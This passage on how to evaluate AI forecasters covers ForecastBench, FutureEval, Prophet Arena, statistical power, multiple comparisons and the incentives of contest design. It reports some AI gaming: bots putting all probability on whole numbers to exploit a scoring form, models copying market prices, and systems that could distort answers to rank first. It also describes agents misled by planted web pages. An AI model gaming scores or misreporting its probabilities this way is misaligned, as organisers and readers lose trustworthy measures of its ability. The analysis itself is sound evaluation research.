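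The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" on the night of November 15 to 16, US Eastern time. 404 Media's *Unauthorized Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* dates the false advance most of a day earlier. Responsible Statecraft reports that the institute removed a researcher's name from its maps on November 18. The institute's statement doesn't mention betting, and the claim that someone made the edit to win a bet remains unproven.

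An AI judge instructed to read this map would have given the same wrong answer. Allen and colleagues explain that software can prove that data came from a particular website but not that the website was right. A backup source may not help either. CryptoSlate's *How Polymarket war betting is putting civilians at risk* describes contracts that name a second map in case the institute's is unavailable, but here the institute's map was available and wrong.

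A grading rule that checks several sources can still fail if they all depend on one measurement. In April 2026, Polymarket users twice won bets on unexpected temperature spikes in Paris. The French weather agency then filed a complaint about tampering with a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Kim in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that betting on each of the contracts was more than double the usual volume. Many weather sites could have repeated a false reading from that sensor, so a careful rule would compare it with readings from nearby stations.

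It also helps to wait before settling a question. The Institute for the Study of War now adds a note to its map when the day's changes are final, so a question could count only a final map, or it could require the same result on two consecutive days. The Myrnohrad edit lasted less than a day and would have failed the two-day test. The forecaster in the Arena example could likewise require an open model to hold the top score on both December 24 and December 31, which would make a brief error or a burst of fake votes less likely to decide the answer.

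## How many predictions make a track record

Even when a forecaster registers every prediction and the grader makes no mistakes, a record can be too short for readers to tell skill from luck. For example, Samaya beat the analysts' consensus on 40 companies out of 50, but someone who always guessed just above the consensus would do at least that well about 31% of the time.

Probability forecasts have the same problem. Suppose a market gives each of ten independent events a 50% chance, and a model gives each of them 65%. The model gets the better Brier score if at least six of the events happen, which has a 38% chance of occurring if the market's 50% is correct. If the model's 65% is correct, the model still has a 25% chance of scoring worse than the market.

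### How much an edge varies by luck

On one question with market price b, forecast p and outcome o (1 or 0), a forecaster's edge over the market is

(b − o)² − (p − o)² = b² − p² − 2(b − p)o.

If the true probability is q, o averages q, and the expected edge is (b − q)² − (p − q)². This is positive whenever the forecast is closer to q than the price is, so a forecaster can beat the market without being exactly right.

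Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, who designed Foresight Arena, also derive how much the edge varies by luck. The price and the forecast are fixed, so the only random part is o, which has a variance of q(1 − q). The formula multiplies o by 2(b − p), and multiplying a random quantity by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant. The variance of the edge on one question is therefore

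4q(1 − q)(b − p)².

A forecaster's record gets noisier the more its forecasts differ from the price. One that copies the price has no edge and no variance. Bold forecasts increase the standard error under Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula, although they write the opposite at one point. Boldness makes skill easier to detect only when the forecaster is right, because the expected edge then grows faster than the noise.

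### From 44 questions to several thousand

Suppose the market price is 50%, the model says 65%, and 65% is correct. The model gains 0.1275 when the event happens and loses 0.1725 when it doesn't, so its expected edge is 0.0225. The gain or loss on any one question is several times larger than that edge.

A researcher who wants to know whether the edge is real usually sets a pass mark that a forecaster with no edge would reach only 5% of the time (5% one-sided significance). The test should also have enough questions that a forecaster with the expected edge would pass 80% of the time (80% power). The average edge over n independent questions has a standard error, or typical error due to luck, of √(variance ÷ n). The pass mark is 1.645 standard errors above zero, and the true edge must be another 0.842 above that to give 80% power. The number of questions needed is therefore

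n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × variance ÷ edge².

Here the variance is 4 × 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.15², or about 0.0205, and n is about 250. The value of n depends heavily on how far the market price is from the true probability. The table assumes a market price of 50% and a forecaster who gives the exact true probability.

| Forecast | Expected edge | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0025 | about 2,450 |
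| 65% | 0.0225 | about 250 |
| 80% | 0.09 | about 44 |

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes 348 predictions to detect an edge of 0.02 and 1,392 to detect one of 0.01. They use the same significance and power, and assume the questions are independent, the forecasts differ from the price by 15 percentage points, and the outcomes are as uncertain as possible (q = 0.5). Halving the edge quadruples the number of predictions needed. With a forecast of 65% and a price of 50%, an edge of 0.01 means the true chance is about 61%, so the forecast is on the correct side of the price but about 4 points too high.

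They recommend at least 20 rounds, or about 140 predictions, before drawing any conclusion about how agents rank. After 140 questions, the forecaster who correctly says 65% would still fail the test about 41% of the time. Detecting an edge of 0.005, the size of the lead at the top of their simulated leaderboard, would take 5,567 predictions, or 796 rounds. At 200 rounds a year, which they think is feasible, that would take about four years, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

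The variance formula also works for two forecasters, with the second one's forecast in place of the market price. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities*, uses it to give a rule of thumb. If two people's forecasts typically differ by ten points, their average Brier scores over 100 questions should differ by more than 0.02 before anyone concludes that one is better. MacKay won a 2010 World Cup forecasting contest in the University of York's mathematics department by 0.002 over 64 matches, and concludes the win was probably luck.

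### Questions that share a cause

The sample sizes apply only if each question is a separate test. Five questions about tariffs, taxes and appointments after a US presidential election may all depend on who wins it. A forecaster who correctly predicted the winner, through skill or luck, could get all five right because of that one prediction.

If questions come in groups of m, and the edges within a group have a correlation of r, then n questions contain as much information as n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, 250 questions in 50 groups of five contain as much information as about 83 independent questions. The forecaster who correctly says 65% would need about 750 such questions instead of 250 independent ones.

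The correlation depends on the forecasts as well as the events. If a model gives higher probabilities than the market to two events that tend to happen together, it will tend to beat the market on both or lose to it on both. If its probability is higher than the market's for one event and lower for the other, a gain on one will tend to partly offset a loss on the other.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov acknowledge that their formula would fail if several questions were about the same election, and suggest a block bootstrap. An ordinary bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing a new set of questions at random from the original set thousands of times, allowing repeats, and measuring how much the score varies. A block bootstrap draws whole groups, so all the questions about one election are included or left out together. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), a test of whether language models can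 predict the results of training other language models, uses this method on groups of related training runs. On 147 questions, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.03 higher than LC-PFN, a program built to extrapolate training curves, but the 95% interval ran from −0.03 to 0.11, so Claude may have been slightly worse.

Resampling can't correct for a single event that affects nearly every question. For example, if a test were held entirely in the spring of 2020, adding more questions from that period would still leave only one pandemic in the sample.

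### Stopping while ahead

A forecaster with no skill will usually be ahead of the market at some point. Suppose the market gives 100 events a 40% chance each, the forecaster gives them 60%, and the true chance is 50%. Neither is better, and each question raises or lowers the forecaster's lead by 0.2 with equal probability. The forecaster has a 46% chance of being ahead after all 100 questions, but a 92% chance of being ahead at some point. A developer who can choose when to announce the result can therefore nearly always announce a lead.

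Requiring statistical significance reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when run once will give at least one about 19% of the time when run on all the results so far after each of ten equal batches. Foresight Arena's scores accumulate without an end date, and anyone can check them after any round, so someone could easily inflate the false alarm rate this way by accident.

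The simplest protection is to register a stopping date or a number of questions in advance. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, offer another, a confidence sequence. This is a running series of intervals for the difference between two forecasters' scores, with, for example, a 95% chance that every interval in the series is right. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that an ordinary interval's guarantee holds only if the researcher fixes the sample size or the stopping rule before seeing any data. With a confidence sequence, a developer can check the results every day and stop at any time. The intervals are wider, though, so it usually takes more questions to establish the same edge.

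A forecaster can also stop taking risks without leaving the contest by copying the market price on every remaining question, which keeps its total edge where it is and adds no more noise. MacKay did something similar in the York contest, switching to more cautious forecasts while leading with a few matches to go. These forecasts turned out to be almost the same as the bookmakers' odds, which the person in second place had been copying throughout, so that person could no longer catch up.

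A fixed end date doesn't prevent this. MacKay suggests collecting all forecasts before the first event, but then forecasters can't use later news. For an AI system, the organiser could instead keep the model and its instructions the same throughout the test and withhold its score from it.

### The luckiest of many entrants

If 100 forecasters with no edge each take a test with a 5% false alarm rate, about five will pass by luck. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 99.4%. After 250 questions on which they typically differ from the market by 15 points, the luckiest will have an apparent edge of about 0.023, which is as large as the real edge of the forecaster who correctly said 65%.

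Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated contests with 300 entrants and 100 questions. The entrants' probability estimates were typically off by anywhere from almost 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate entrant, and the very best never won. Accuracy still helped in head-to-head comparisons, where a forecaster typically off by 10 points beat one typically off by 15 about 78% of the time.

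Aldous explains the paradox with 100 events that each have a 50% chance. A perfect forecaster always says 50% and always gets a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random gets a worse score on average, 0.26, but luck typically moves it by about 0.01 either way, so they have around a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. With dozens of such people in the contest, one of them almost certainly will. The best forecasters give nearly the same answers, so together they have little more chance of winning than one of them alone.

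The result depends on how accurate the entrants are. When even the best entrants were typically off by 15 points, the winner was much more likely to be one of them. Aldous also assumed that entrants make independent errors, but real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction.

Researchers can account for the number of entrants by making the test stricter. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of 100 entrants needs a result that luck would produce only 0.05% of the time. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but the forecaster who correctly says 65% would need about 690 questions instead of 250.

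Another approach controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims among the entrants declared to have an edge. The usual method, Benjamini-Hochberg, lists entrants from lowest to highest p-value, the probability that luck alone would produce a result at least as good as theirs. With 100 entrants and a 5% rate, the p-value limit is 0.05% for the first on the list, 0.1% for the second and 1% for the twentieth. The method finds the last entrant within their own limit and passes that entrant and everyone above them. It is less strict when many entrants are good, and it suits someone who wants a shortlist and can tolerate a few mistakes. Someone who wants to know whether one particular winner is skilled needs stronger evidence.

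Either correction works only if it counts every test. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies its corrections to all pairs of models, so users can't correct only for the comparisons they want to report. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) controlled the false discovery rate across 527 ForecastBench entries.

An organiser can avoid the stricter threshold by retesting the leader on 250 new questions. There is then only one contender, and its earlier luck doesn't carry over. The organiser has to choose the contender before the new questions resolve and leave the old results out of the second test.

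### Betting to win

A lucky winner may have made an honest mistake or taken a risk on purpose. A contest with a prize for first place encourages such risks because it doesn't reward the best expected score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one question and two forecasters. One believes that an event has an 80% chance, and the other says 90%. If the first answers honestly, they win only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If they say 95% instead, they win if it does happen, which they think has an 80% chance.

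People do this in real contests. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 college basketball prediction contest on Kaggle, a machine learning competition site. Landgraf modelled both the games and rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who tried to "deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning".

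Betting on a shared cause is a particularly effective way to do this. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a hidden coin toss that affects a long series of visible ones. Each visible toss has a two-thirds chance of heads if the hidden coin lands heads, and a one-third chance if it lands tails. A forecaster who doesn't know the hidden result should give heads a 50% chance every time. One gambler always says two-thirds, and another always says one-third.

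| Forecaster | Log score if hidden coin is heads | Log score if hidden coin is tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always says two-thirds | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Always says one-third | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Always says 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Lower scores are better. Each gambler expects an average score of about 0.75, worse than the honest forecaster's 0.69. But over enough tosses, one of the gamblers will almost certainly come first and the honest forecaster second. If one gambler competes against any number of honest forecasters, the gambler has about a 50% chance of winning.

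In September 2024, an AI system could have done the same with questions about American policy in 2025. An honest system would have worked out its answers for a Republican win and for a Democratic win, then averaged them, weighted by the chance of each. A system built to rank first would have picked one party and answered as if it had already won.

Paleka and colleagues don't know whether current language models do this, and they doubt that the models are consistent enough. But it can also happen unintentionally. If many models enter and they lean different ways on the election, the top-ranked model will probably be one that was overconfident in the right direction.

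Forecasters can sometimes improve their chance of a top finish by misreporting their probabilities, even when the questions are unrelated. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probabilities in a contest with five questions and 30 rivals. The questions asked for a range of numerical values, and the scoring followed Metaculus's rules. The forecaster finished in the top three 13.46% of the time when answering honestly, 16.2% when distorting one answer, and 17.3% when distorting two. Luck probably exaggerates the gain a little, because Sempere and Lawsen tried many distortions and kept the best, and each estimate, based on 5,000 simulated contests, has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The benefit of distorting a single answer mostly disappeared once a contest had more than about ten questions.

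They also simulated a contest with ten yes-or-no questions. Some skilled forecasters took the question they thought was closest to 50% and changed their answer to 0% or 100% at random. They reached the top five more often than equally skilled forecasters who answered honestly. Unskilled forecasters also reached the top five more often than the skilled, honest ones, because unskilled forecasters' scores varied more.

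### What the remedies cost

Holding the test over several separate periods makes a gamble on a shared cause much less likely to succeed. In the coin example, a gambler who faces a new hidden coin in each period has a 50% chance of beating the honest forecaster's average over one period, about 19% over five and about 5% over ten. Paleka and colleagues point out that the forecast dates must change too. If a system answers all its questions in September 2024, the same election affects them whether they resolve in March or in October 2025. With live questions, ten separate periods could take years.

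They also suggest borrowing risk-adjusted scores from finance, where investors compare a fund's average return with how much its returns vary. An organiser could mark down a forecaster whose results swing widely from one period to the next. But measuring those swings also takes many periods, and the penalty could discourage honest forecasters from disagreeing with the market.

The main drawback of reporting uncertainty is that there may be no clear winner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported uncertainty intervals in July 2026 and noted that many of them overlapped substantially. Such intervals will be too narrow unless they account for related questions and the number of entrants.

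Organisers could remove the incentive to gamble by paying every forecaster in proportion to their average score. According to *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024), giving the prize to the forecaster with the highest total score is still the most popular design, although researchers have long known that it doesn't reward honesty. Witkowski and colleagues say it survives because one large prize is easier to administer than many small payments and attracts more attention, as Netflix found when it offered $1 million for better film recommendations.

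Their alternative keeps the single prize but awards it by lottery, with better chances for better scores. With one question and two forecasters, the better scorer's chance of winning is 50% plus half the difference between their Brier scores. Forecasters do best by reporting their honest probabilities, but a more skilled forecaster is only slightly more likely to win. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 80% beats one who says 90% only 50.5% of the time.

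One proposal for contests with many independent events is to hold a separate lottery on each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The better forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of events grows, but this can require many events. If two forecasters disagreed in the same way on every event, it would take about 27,000 events to give the better one a 95% chance of the prize. If both answered honestly, comparing their average scores would give the better one the same chance after about 170 events.

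Changing how the prize works may also not be enough, because a company can earn more from saying that its system came first than from the prize. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping the winners anonymous and paying them more to make up for the lost publicity. That might work for hobbyists, but an AI company that wants to advertise its system would have little reason to enter.

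## ForecastBench and other tests on unresolved questions

Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute asks AI systems 500 questions about the future for its benchmark, ForecastBench. It collects the answers within a day and grades them over the next ten years. The institute has changed the rules considerably since Karger and colleagues described the first version in 2024.

### One round, from October 2025 to November 2035

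Every day at midnight UTC, software adds new questions to a bank and removes any that have resolved. In 2024, about a third of the bank was market questions, which came from the betting and forecasting sites Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. An example from September 2025 is whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The rest were dataset questions, which the software writes by filling in templates from public records such as share prices, inflation figures and counts of riots. An example is whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the 400-metre individual medley record on October 28, 2025. Because the questions come from outside sites and fixed templates, entrants can't supply questions that suit their own systems.

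*Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, gives the timetable for the round due on November 9, 2025, an early one open to outside teams. The software drew the questions on October 30, ten days earlier. In the 2024 design, it takes equal numbers from each source and spreads them evenly over topics, so a system tuned to predict share prices can't win on those questions alone.

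Drawing the question set early gives the institute time to ask people the same questions when it wants a human comparison. AI teams received the questions at 00:00 UTC on November 9 and had to upload their answers by the end of that day. This short window gives them few chances to game the test, and everyone works from the same day's news.

The short window is also meant to keep people from answering in the AI's place, though it only makes human help more expensive. Karger and colleagues chose 1,000 questions because nobody could practically answer that many by hand in 24 hours. The current set has 500. In the institute's survey, members of the public answered 20 questions in about an hour, and at that pace 25 people could answer all 500 in the same time. A company could spend less by having a few experts correct only its system's lowest-confidence answers.

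Teams have to answer nearly all the questions, so they have little to gain from skipping hard ones, however the software fills in missing answers. In 2024 it filled them in on market questions with the crowd's forecast. Dominus, who published an outside analysis under a pseudonym in August 2026, reports that the leaderboard now requires answers to 95% of the questions and fills in the rest with forecasts of 50%. The old rule may not be entirely gone, because the scoring data still include a stand-in forecaster whose answers match the market price on every resolved market question.

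The institute publishes every team's answers a day after the deadline. Anyone who downloads the files can detect later changes by either the team or the organiser.

Grading starts about two weeks after the deadline. Each dataset question asks for up to eight probabilities, for dates 7, 30, 90 and 180 days ahead and one, three, five and ten years ahead. The last forecasts from this round resolve in November 2035. The long horizons stop a system from doing well overall just by assuming that next week will look like this week, though for now most of the resolved questions are short-term. The eight forecasts are also far from independent, since one jump in a share price can decide several of them.

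Market questions take a single probability and may stay open for years. In the 2024 design, the software scores each forecast against the crowd's latest forecast until the question resolves, then replaces that provisional score with a final one. This penalizes answering 99% to every question that can only resolve early as "yes". If the crowd gives a Mars landing a 2% chance, a forecast of 99% has a provisional squared error of 0.94. But a forecaster who rightly disagrees with the crowd also scores poorly until the question resolves.

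A new system joins the main leaderboard 50 days after its first submission, which for this round was December 29. The wait makes it harder to present early luck as success. An early board, which covers only dataset questions, still shows results after about ten days. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on that board in March 2026, and that three of them had dropped below by mid-April. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in pointing this out, but the example is fair. Even 50 days is a compromise, because rankings can still change afterward. Dominus cites an analysis by the institute in which only about 70% of the models in the top quarter on market questions at 50 days kept their place.

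The main changes since 2024 are these:

| | 2024 paper | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per round | 1,000, half of them combinations | 500, with no combinations |
| Forecasts per entry | about 11,250 | up to 2,250 |
| Wait before ranking | none | 50 days |
| Main score | Brier score | Brier Index, adjusted for difficulty |
| Leaderboards | one main board | tournament, baseline and preliminary |

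Each combination question paired two events and asked for the probability of every possible joint outcome, to test whether forecasters saw how the events were connected.

The tournament board accepts any method, including web search, extra training and several models working together. The baseline board tests models without tools to show how much the models themselves are improving. Dominus reports that the institute plans to retire the baseline board.

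### The price on the question sheet

Each market question comes with a freeze value, the market price on the day the software draws the question set. A team answering on November 9 therefore saw the price from October 30. Dataset questions come with a similar starting value, such as a chess player's current rating. The superforecasters saw these values in 2024 too. On the baseline board, models get the starting values for dataset questions but no market prices.

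The obvious way for a model to exploit a freeze value is to repeat it as its own forecast. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that GPT-4.5 had given the exact market price on 26 of 122 questions, and that its typical answer was half a percentage point from the market price. At the time, it led the other models on market questions, including newer ones. Market prices are usually good forecasts, so a model that copies them gets a good Brier score without doing any research.

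Removing the price from the prompt wouldn't solve this for systems that can search the web, because they can look up a newer, more accurate price. On 3,175 resolved questions, Dominus found that the freeze value had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the price on the due date had a score of 0.0767.

To deal with copying, the institute subtracts the squared error of the market price on the due date from the forecaster's squared error, so a negative score means the forecaster beat the market. Copying the live price gives a score of zero, and copying the freeze value gives a score slightly above zero on average.

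### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The same subtraction lets the institute compare systems that entered in different rounds. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 70% chance when the market gives it 60%, another gives a different event 90% when the market gives it 95%, and both events happen. The forecasters' squared errors are 0.09 and 0.01, and the market's are 0.16 and 0.0025. Subtracting the market's error from each forecaster's leaves −0.07 for the first and +0.0075 for the second. The first forecaster scores better despite its larger squared error because it was more accurate than the market, while the second was less accurate.

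Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from all forecasters' scores on them. The method, two-way fixed effects, treats each score as the sum of one part due to the forecaster and one part due to the question. In a simplified case, model X answers only the spring questions and scores 0.20, while model Y answers only the autumn questions and scores 0.15. Model Z answers both sets and scores 0.18 in spring and 0.10 in autumn. X was 0.02 worse than Z and Y was 0.05 worse, so X ranks ahead of Y even though its raw score is worse.

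This works only if Z was equally good in both seasons. If its knowledge had gone out of date by autumn and it scored 0.14 instead of 0.10, Y would appear to be only 0.01 worse than Z and would overtake X. Old models can therefore make new questions look harder than they are, and new models look better than they are. To correct for this, the institute leaves models out of the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past their training cutoff, according to Dominus.

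The comparison with people depends heavily on this adjustment. The 39 superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so they have no questions in common. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the relative positions of GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters depend entirely on models that came in between. An indirect comparison like this becomes less reliable with each additional step. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced a new superforecaster round for the fall.

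The adjustment is still much better than ignoring difficulty. Dominus reports that in the institute's simulations, a ranking by raw Brier scores correlated at 0.64 with the forecasters' true order, and a ranking by adjusted scores correlated at 0.91.

### Working out a Brier Index

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown scores on a scale from 0 to 100, with higher numbers better. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

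Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

Someone who always answers 50% has an index of 50. An index of 70 is what a forecaster would get by giving 70% to everything that happened and 30% to everything that didn't. It doesn't mean that 70% of the answers were right.

The superforecasters' score on market questions shows how the adjustment and the index are calculated. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had resolved. Their Brier score on these was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173. To put this back on the scale of a Brier score, the software adds the market's average Brier score over all resolved market questions, which was then 0.0769. The result is 0.0596. Its square root is 0.244, and (1 − 0.244) × 100 is 75.6, the figure on the leaderboard.

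The average in this calculation changes as more questions resolve. In April it was about 0.056, and the same −0.0173 gave the superforecasters an index of 80.3. They lost nearly five points in four months without changing a forecast. Indexes from different months therefore can't be compared, and a company could mislead readers by quoting its best month.

The index also makes copying look more impressive than it is. Dominus calculates that submitting the freeze value every time would have scored about 70.9 on market questions in August, well above 50, which seems to be the score of a forecaster who knows nothing. The institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the freeze value and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better by copying it. Dominus suggests drawing a line on the leaderboard at the score for copying, which would take the institute almost no work.

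Kučinskas and colleagues originally wrote that the index was a strictly proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. The Forecasting Research Institute agreed that this was an error after a reader objected. On a single question, the index depends on the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, which rewards overstating confidence. The leaderboard averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, so this incentive almost disappears over hundreds of questions. Taking the square root doesn't affect the ranking, because a lower average Brier score always means a higher index.

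The overall score gives equal weight to market questions as a group and dataset questions as a group. The superforecasters' 57 market questions therefore count as much as their 521 answers on dataset questions, so a surprise on one market question, such as an election, affects their score about nine times as much as a surprise on one dataset answer, such as a share price.

### Other ways to choose the questions

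FutureEval, Metaculus's series of AI tests, relies more on human judgment. Each season has 300 to 500 questions, many written by Metaculus staff and the rest taken from the main site. This lets the staff ask about important events and avoid the entertainment questions common on betting markets. They can also ask for a number or a choice among several options, while ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions. But the staff's choice of questions influences which systems do well.

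Dataset questions have the opposite weakness. Good Judgment points out that developers now know the templates and data sources, so they can prepare for questions that the superforecasters had to answer without preparation. Studying decades of inflation figures is a legitimate way to get better at forecasting inflation, but that improvement is little evidence of skill on unfamiliar events. The institute said in July that it would update these questions in the fall.

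Other tests take their questions from outside sources. Prophet Arena, from the University of Chicago, uses events that people are already betting on. FutureX, led by researchers at ByteDance, uses software to gather questions from many websites. Another benchmark had AI models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. FIFA's schedule fixed the list, so nobody could add an easy match or drop one that a model had forecast badly, and each result arrived within hours. The organiser still had to decide beforehand whether a match settled on penalties counted as a draw. A list of 104 matches is also short for detecting a modest advantage, and the matches aren't independent. Each finalist played eight, so a model that overrated one of them could repeat that error for weeks.

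### Who runs the model, and with what tools

In FutureEval, developers run their own bots, which can search the web and combine models. In the spring 2026 season, Metaculus released a question every two hours and closed it after 90 minutes. Anyone helping their bot by hand would have had to be available around the clock for weeks, which is harder than working through ForecastBench's single busy day. The rules also ban human involvement, allow one prize-eligible bot per user and require developers to let Metaculus inspect their code.

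Developers may change their bots during the season, for example by switching to a newer model, so a season's score reflects a developer's work rather than the performance of one fixed system. Metaculus also ran 65 bots of its own in the spring and kept them the same throughout. Most shared a prompt and a news service and differed only in the underlying model, so their scores are better evidence about which model forecasts well. Prophet Arena goes further by giving every model the same prepared news and market prices. Differences in the results therefore come from how the models use evidence, but the test can't show which model would find the best evidence on its own.

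Letting systems search for themselves is closer to how people use them, but it also exposes them to false information. FutureX tested agents with fabricated web pages and found that the pages could mislead them. Asking about the future doesn't prevent this, because a false report can appear before the outcome as easily as after it. A rival, or a bettor hoping to move a market, could plant one. ForecastBench's entrants have little time to do this after seeing the question set, but its market questions may already have been on Polymarket or Metaculus for months.

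FutureEval hides forecasts so that bots can't copy them, whereas ForecastBench removes the reward for copying. In the spring, bots couldn't see the forecasts of the ten professionals Metaculus had hired. In an earlier tournament, they also had to answer shared questions before the site revealed the crowd's forecast. A similar question may still be trading on another site, so hiding forecasts works best when Metaculus has written an original question.

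FutureEval's scores compare forecasters directly. If a bot gives 80% to an event that happens and a professional gives it 70%, the bot gains 100 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.7), or about 13 points. The bot tournament compares each bot with all the other entrants and ranks bots by their total scores. A skipped question adds zero, so a bot can't win by answering only a few questions well. But a bot that expects to do worse than average on a question gains by skipping it.

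Some bot developers found a way to gain points on numerical questions without forecasting better. When Metaculus asked how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, its form allowed fractional answers such as 61.4. Several bots put all their probability on whole numbers, which human forecasters couldn't easily do because they had to draw their forecasts on the screen. Metaculus now converts such questions to whole numbers when it notices the problem.

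Metaculus picks the ten best bots using one group of questions, then compares them with professional forecasters on another group. This way, luck that helped a bot get picked doesn't also raise its score in the comparison. In the spring, 99 questions were available for the comparison.

Prediction Arena uses account balances instead of a scoring rule to score AI models. The models trade on live betting markets with real funds. The exchange records the time and price of every trade, so nobody can backdate a good one, and losing trades stay in the balance. But profit depends on how much a model bets as well as how well it forecasts. Suppose two models both rightly believe that an event priced at 50% has a 65% chance. One stakes 5% of its account and the other stakes half. If the event doesn't happen, the second model loses ten times as large a share of its account despite making the same forecast.

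Trading gives a result every time a price moves, though early gains may be only luck. Metaculus runs MiniBench, a two-week contest with about 60 questions, for developers who want quicker feedback than a four-month season gives. Software writes and resolves the questions, and Metaculus expects the results to be somewhat noisier.

### Trusting the organiser

ForecastBench's question set exists for ten days before AI teams are supposed to see it. Someone at the institute or a participant in a human survey could leak it to a company, which would then have more than a week for research and human review. Nothing in the company's answers would prove the leak. The institute could publish a hash of the set on the first day to show that it didn't alter the questions later, but this wouldn't reveal whether anyone had leaked them.

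Entrants also have to trust whoever cancels questions. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring tournament, about 9%, which is close to the usual rate on its site. The rate doesn't show whether any annulment helped a favourite. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also give Metaculus free model use for its entrants, and Metaculus ranks those companies' models. There is no sign that this has influenced a decision.

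The organiser can also change the grading rule. ForecastBench introduced its difficulty adjustment in October 2025, when the superforecasters' answers were more than a year old and many outcomes were known. The institute had a good reason, since raw scores from different rounds weren't comparable, but it still chose the rule after the answers were in. Public data are the best protection, because anyone can check the scores or apply the old rule to the same files. Dominus used the institute's published code and forecasts to recalculate the superforecasters' market score and got 75.58, against 75.6 on the leaderboard.

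Readers can't tell from the public files who or what produced the forecasts. ForecastBench doesn't require teams to share their code, so readers mostly have to take a team's word for which models it used and whether people helped. Teams can also enter several systems, which gives them extra chances to rank highly. Readers could allow for this when a company called Torchcast held the top three places on the preliminary board in July 2026, because it entered under its own name. Other teams appear anonymously. The institute has their email addresses, but outsiders can't tell whether five anonymous entries come from five teams or from one.

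## What live tests show about AI forecasters

In the first live comparison, ForecastBench's 2024 round, superforecasters were clearly more accurate than every model. Several papers have claimed that AI beats superforecasters, but according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, they relied on backtests, and many of them report that information leaked.

The superforecasters' lead then shrank steadily. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) compared two models released about a year apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.117, and an early version of xAI's Grok 4.20 had 0.102. The superforecasters led Grok by 0.017, which puts their score at about 0.085, so their lead had roughly halved.

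By extending this trend, Bastani and colleagues predicted that models would catch up with the superforecasters overall in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. They expected this to happen in June on dataset questions and in August on market questions. The overall date is later than both, perhaps because the best system on one kind of question wasn't the best on the other. AI systems were slightly ahead of both of these predictions. They matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and one passed them on market questions on June 29.

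### The parity report of July 2026

On July 16, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had "likely reached parity" with superforecasters. The best came from Cassi, a forecasting company, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were close behind. Cassi's system splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and gets forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and gives the final answer.

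The superforecasters were still in first place overall. Lightning Rod, which had its own entry in the test, described the gap as "beginning to close" in *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026), using standings from July 6. The institute claimed that the systems just below the superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable from them. For Cassi, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large in the superforecasters' favour 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's.

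A small test can easily miss a real difference between two forecasters, so a high p-value doesn't show that they are equally good. On market questions, the superforecasters had only 57 resolved forecasts by August. The intervals Dominus calculated imply a standard error of about 0.012 for the gap between Cassi and the superforecasters on these questions. The gap would have to be about 0.03, nearly twice the superforecasters' overall lead in January, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

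Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions, 76.6 to 75.6 on August 10, is therefore weak evidence that it is better. The institute also reported that 17 entries had passed the superforecasters on its preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. These results are weaker evidence than 17 independent wins would be, because every entry is compared with the same human forecasts from 2024. If the superforecasters were unlucky that summer, all 17 entries look better than they should.

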